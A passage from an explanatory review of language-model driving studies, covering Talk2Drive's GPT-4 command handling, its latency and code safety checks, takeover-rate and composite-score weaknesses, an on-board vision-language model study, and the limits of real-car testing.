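Talk2Drive, by Cui and colleagues from the LaMPilot group, gave the language model much less control. Seven drivers spoke to an automated Lexus on a proving ground and in a car park, with commands ranging from "Drive as fast as you can" to "I feel a bit motion-sick right now". Speech recognition turned the words into text, and GPT-4 wrote code that changed settings such as the target speed. Conventional software steered and braked.

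GPT-4 took between 1.2 and 1.9 seconds to answer. At 25 m/s, a car travels 30 to 47 m in that time, so Cui and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for emergency braking or avoiding collisions. They also cite the collisions on LaMPilot-Bench as a reason not to let language models control a car directly. Before the car runs any code, software checks the code's format and blocks unsafe or impossible settings, such as a speed above the limit.

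The Talk2Drive tests measured time-to-collision, comfort, response time and how often the driver took over. A takeover meant that the driver was dissatisfied, not necessarily that the car was in danger. Takeover rates ranged from 7% to 77% with a system that reacted to keywords and from 0% to 31% with Talk2Drive, depending on the situation and how directly people spoke. This is evidence that the language model understood indirect requests better, but a low takeover rate doesn't show that the driving was safe.

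The composite score has a similar weakness, because any time-to-collision below the 1.5-second safety threshold scores zero, however short it is. At a junction where the car was not supposed to yield, the average time-to-collision was 0.89 to 1.04 seconds with Talk2Drive and 1.14 seconds for the human baseline. These all scored zero, so Talk2Drive's smoother driving gave it a higher composite score, about 60 compared with 56, despite its shorter times.

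In *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* (2024), the group put a smaller model in the car to adjust how the steering and speed controllers responded. Drivers took over after 8.33% of indirect instructions, compared with 36.11% with the default controller settings. These rates are consistent with 3 and 13 takeovers in 36 trips each. For moderately direct instructions, the rates are consistent with 2 and 4 takeovers in 33 trips each, too few to show an improvement.

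Tests on a real car include its cameras, steering delays and passengers, but testers can't run thousands of trips or repeat exactly the same traffic with the opposite command. They also can't safely tell a planner to speed up while a pedestrian crosses, which *SafeDriveVLA* does in simulation. The safety driver has to intervene before anyone knows whether the car would have crashed. A more cautious driver might have braked during GPT-6 Astra's wide swing and recorded a failure well before the 49% mark.
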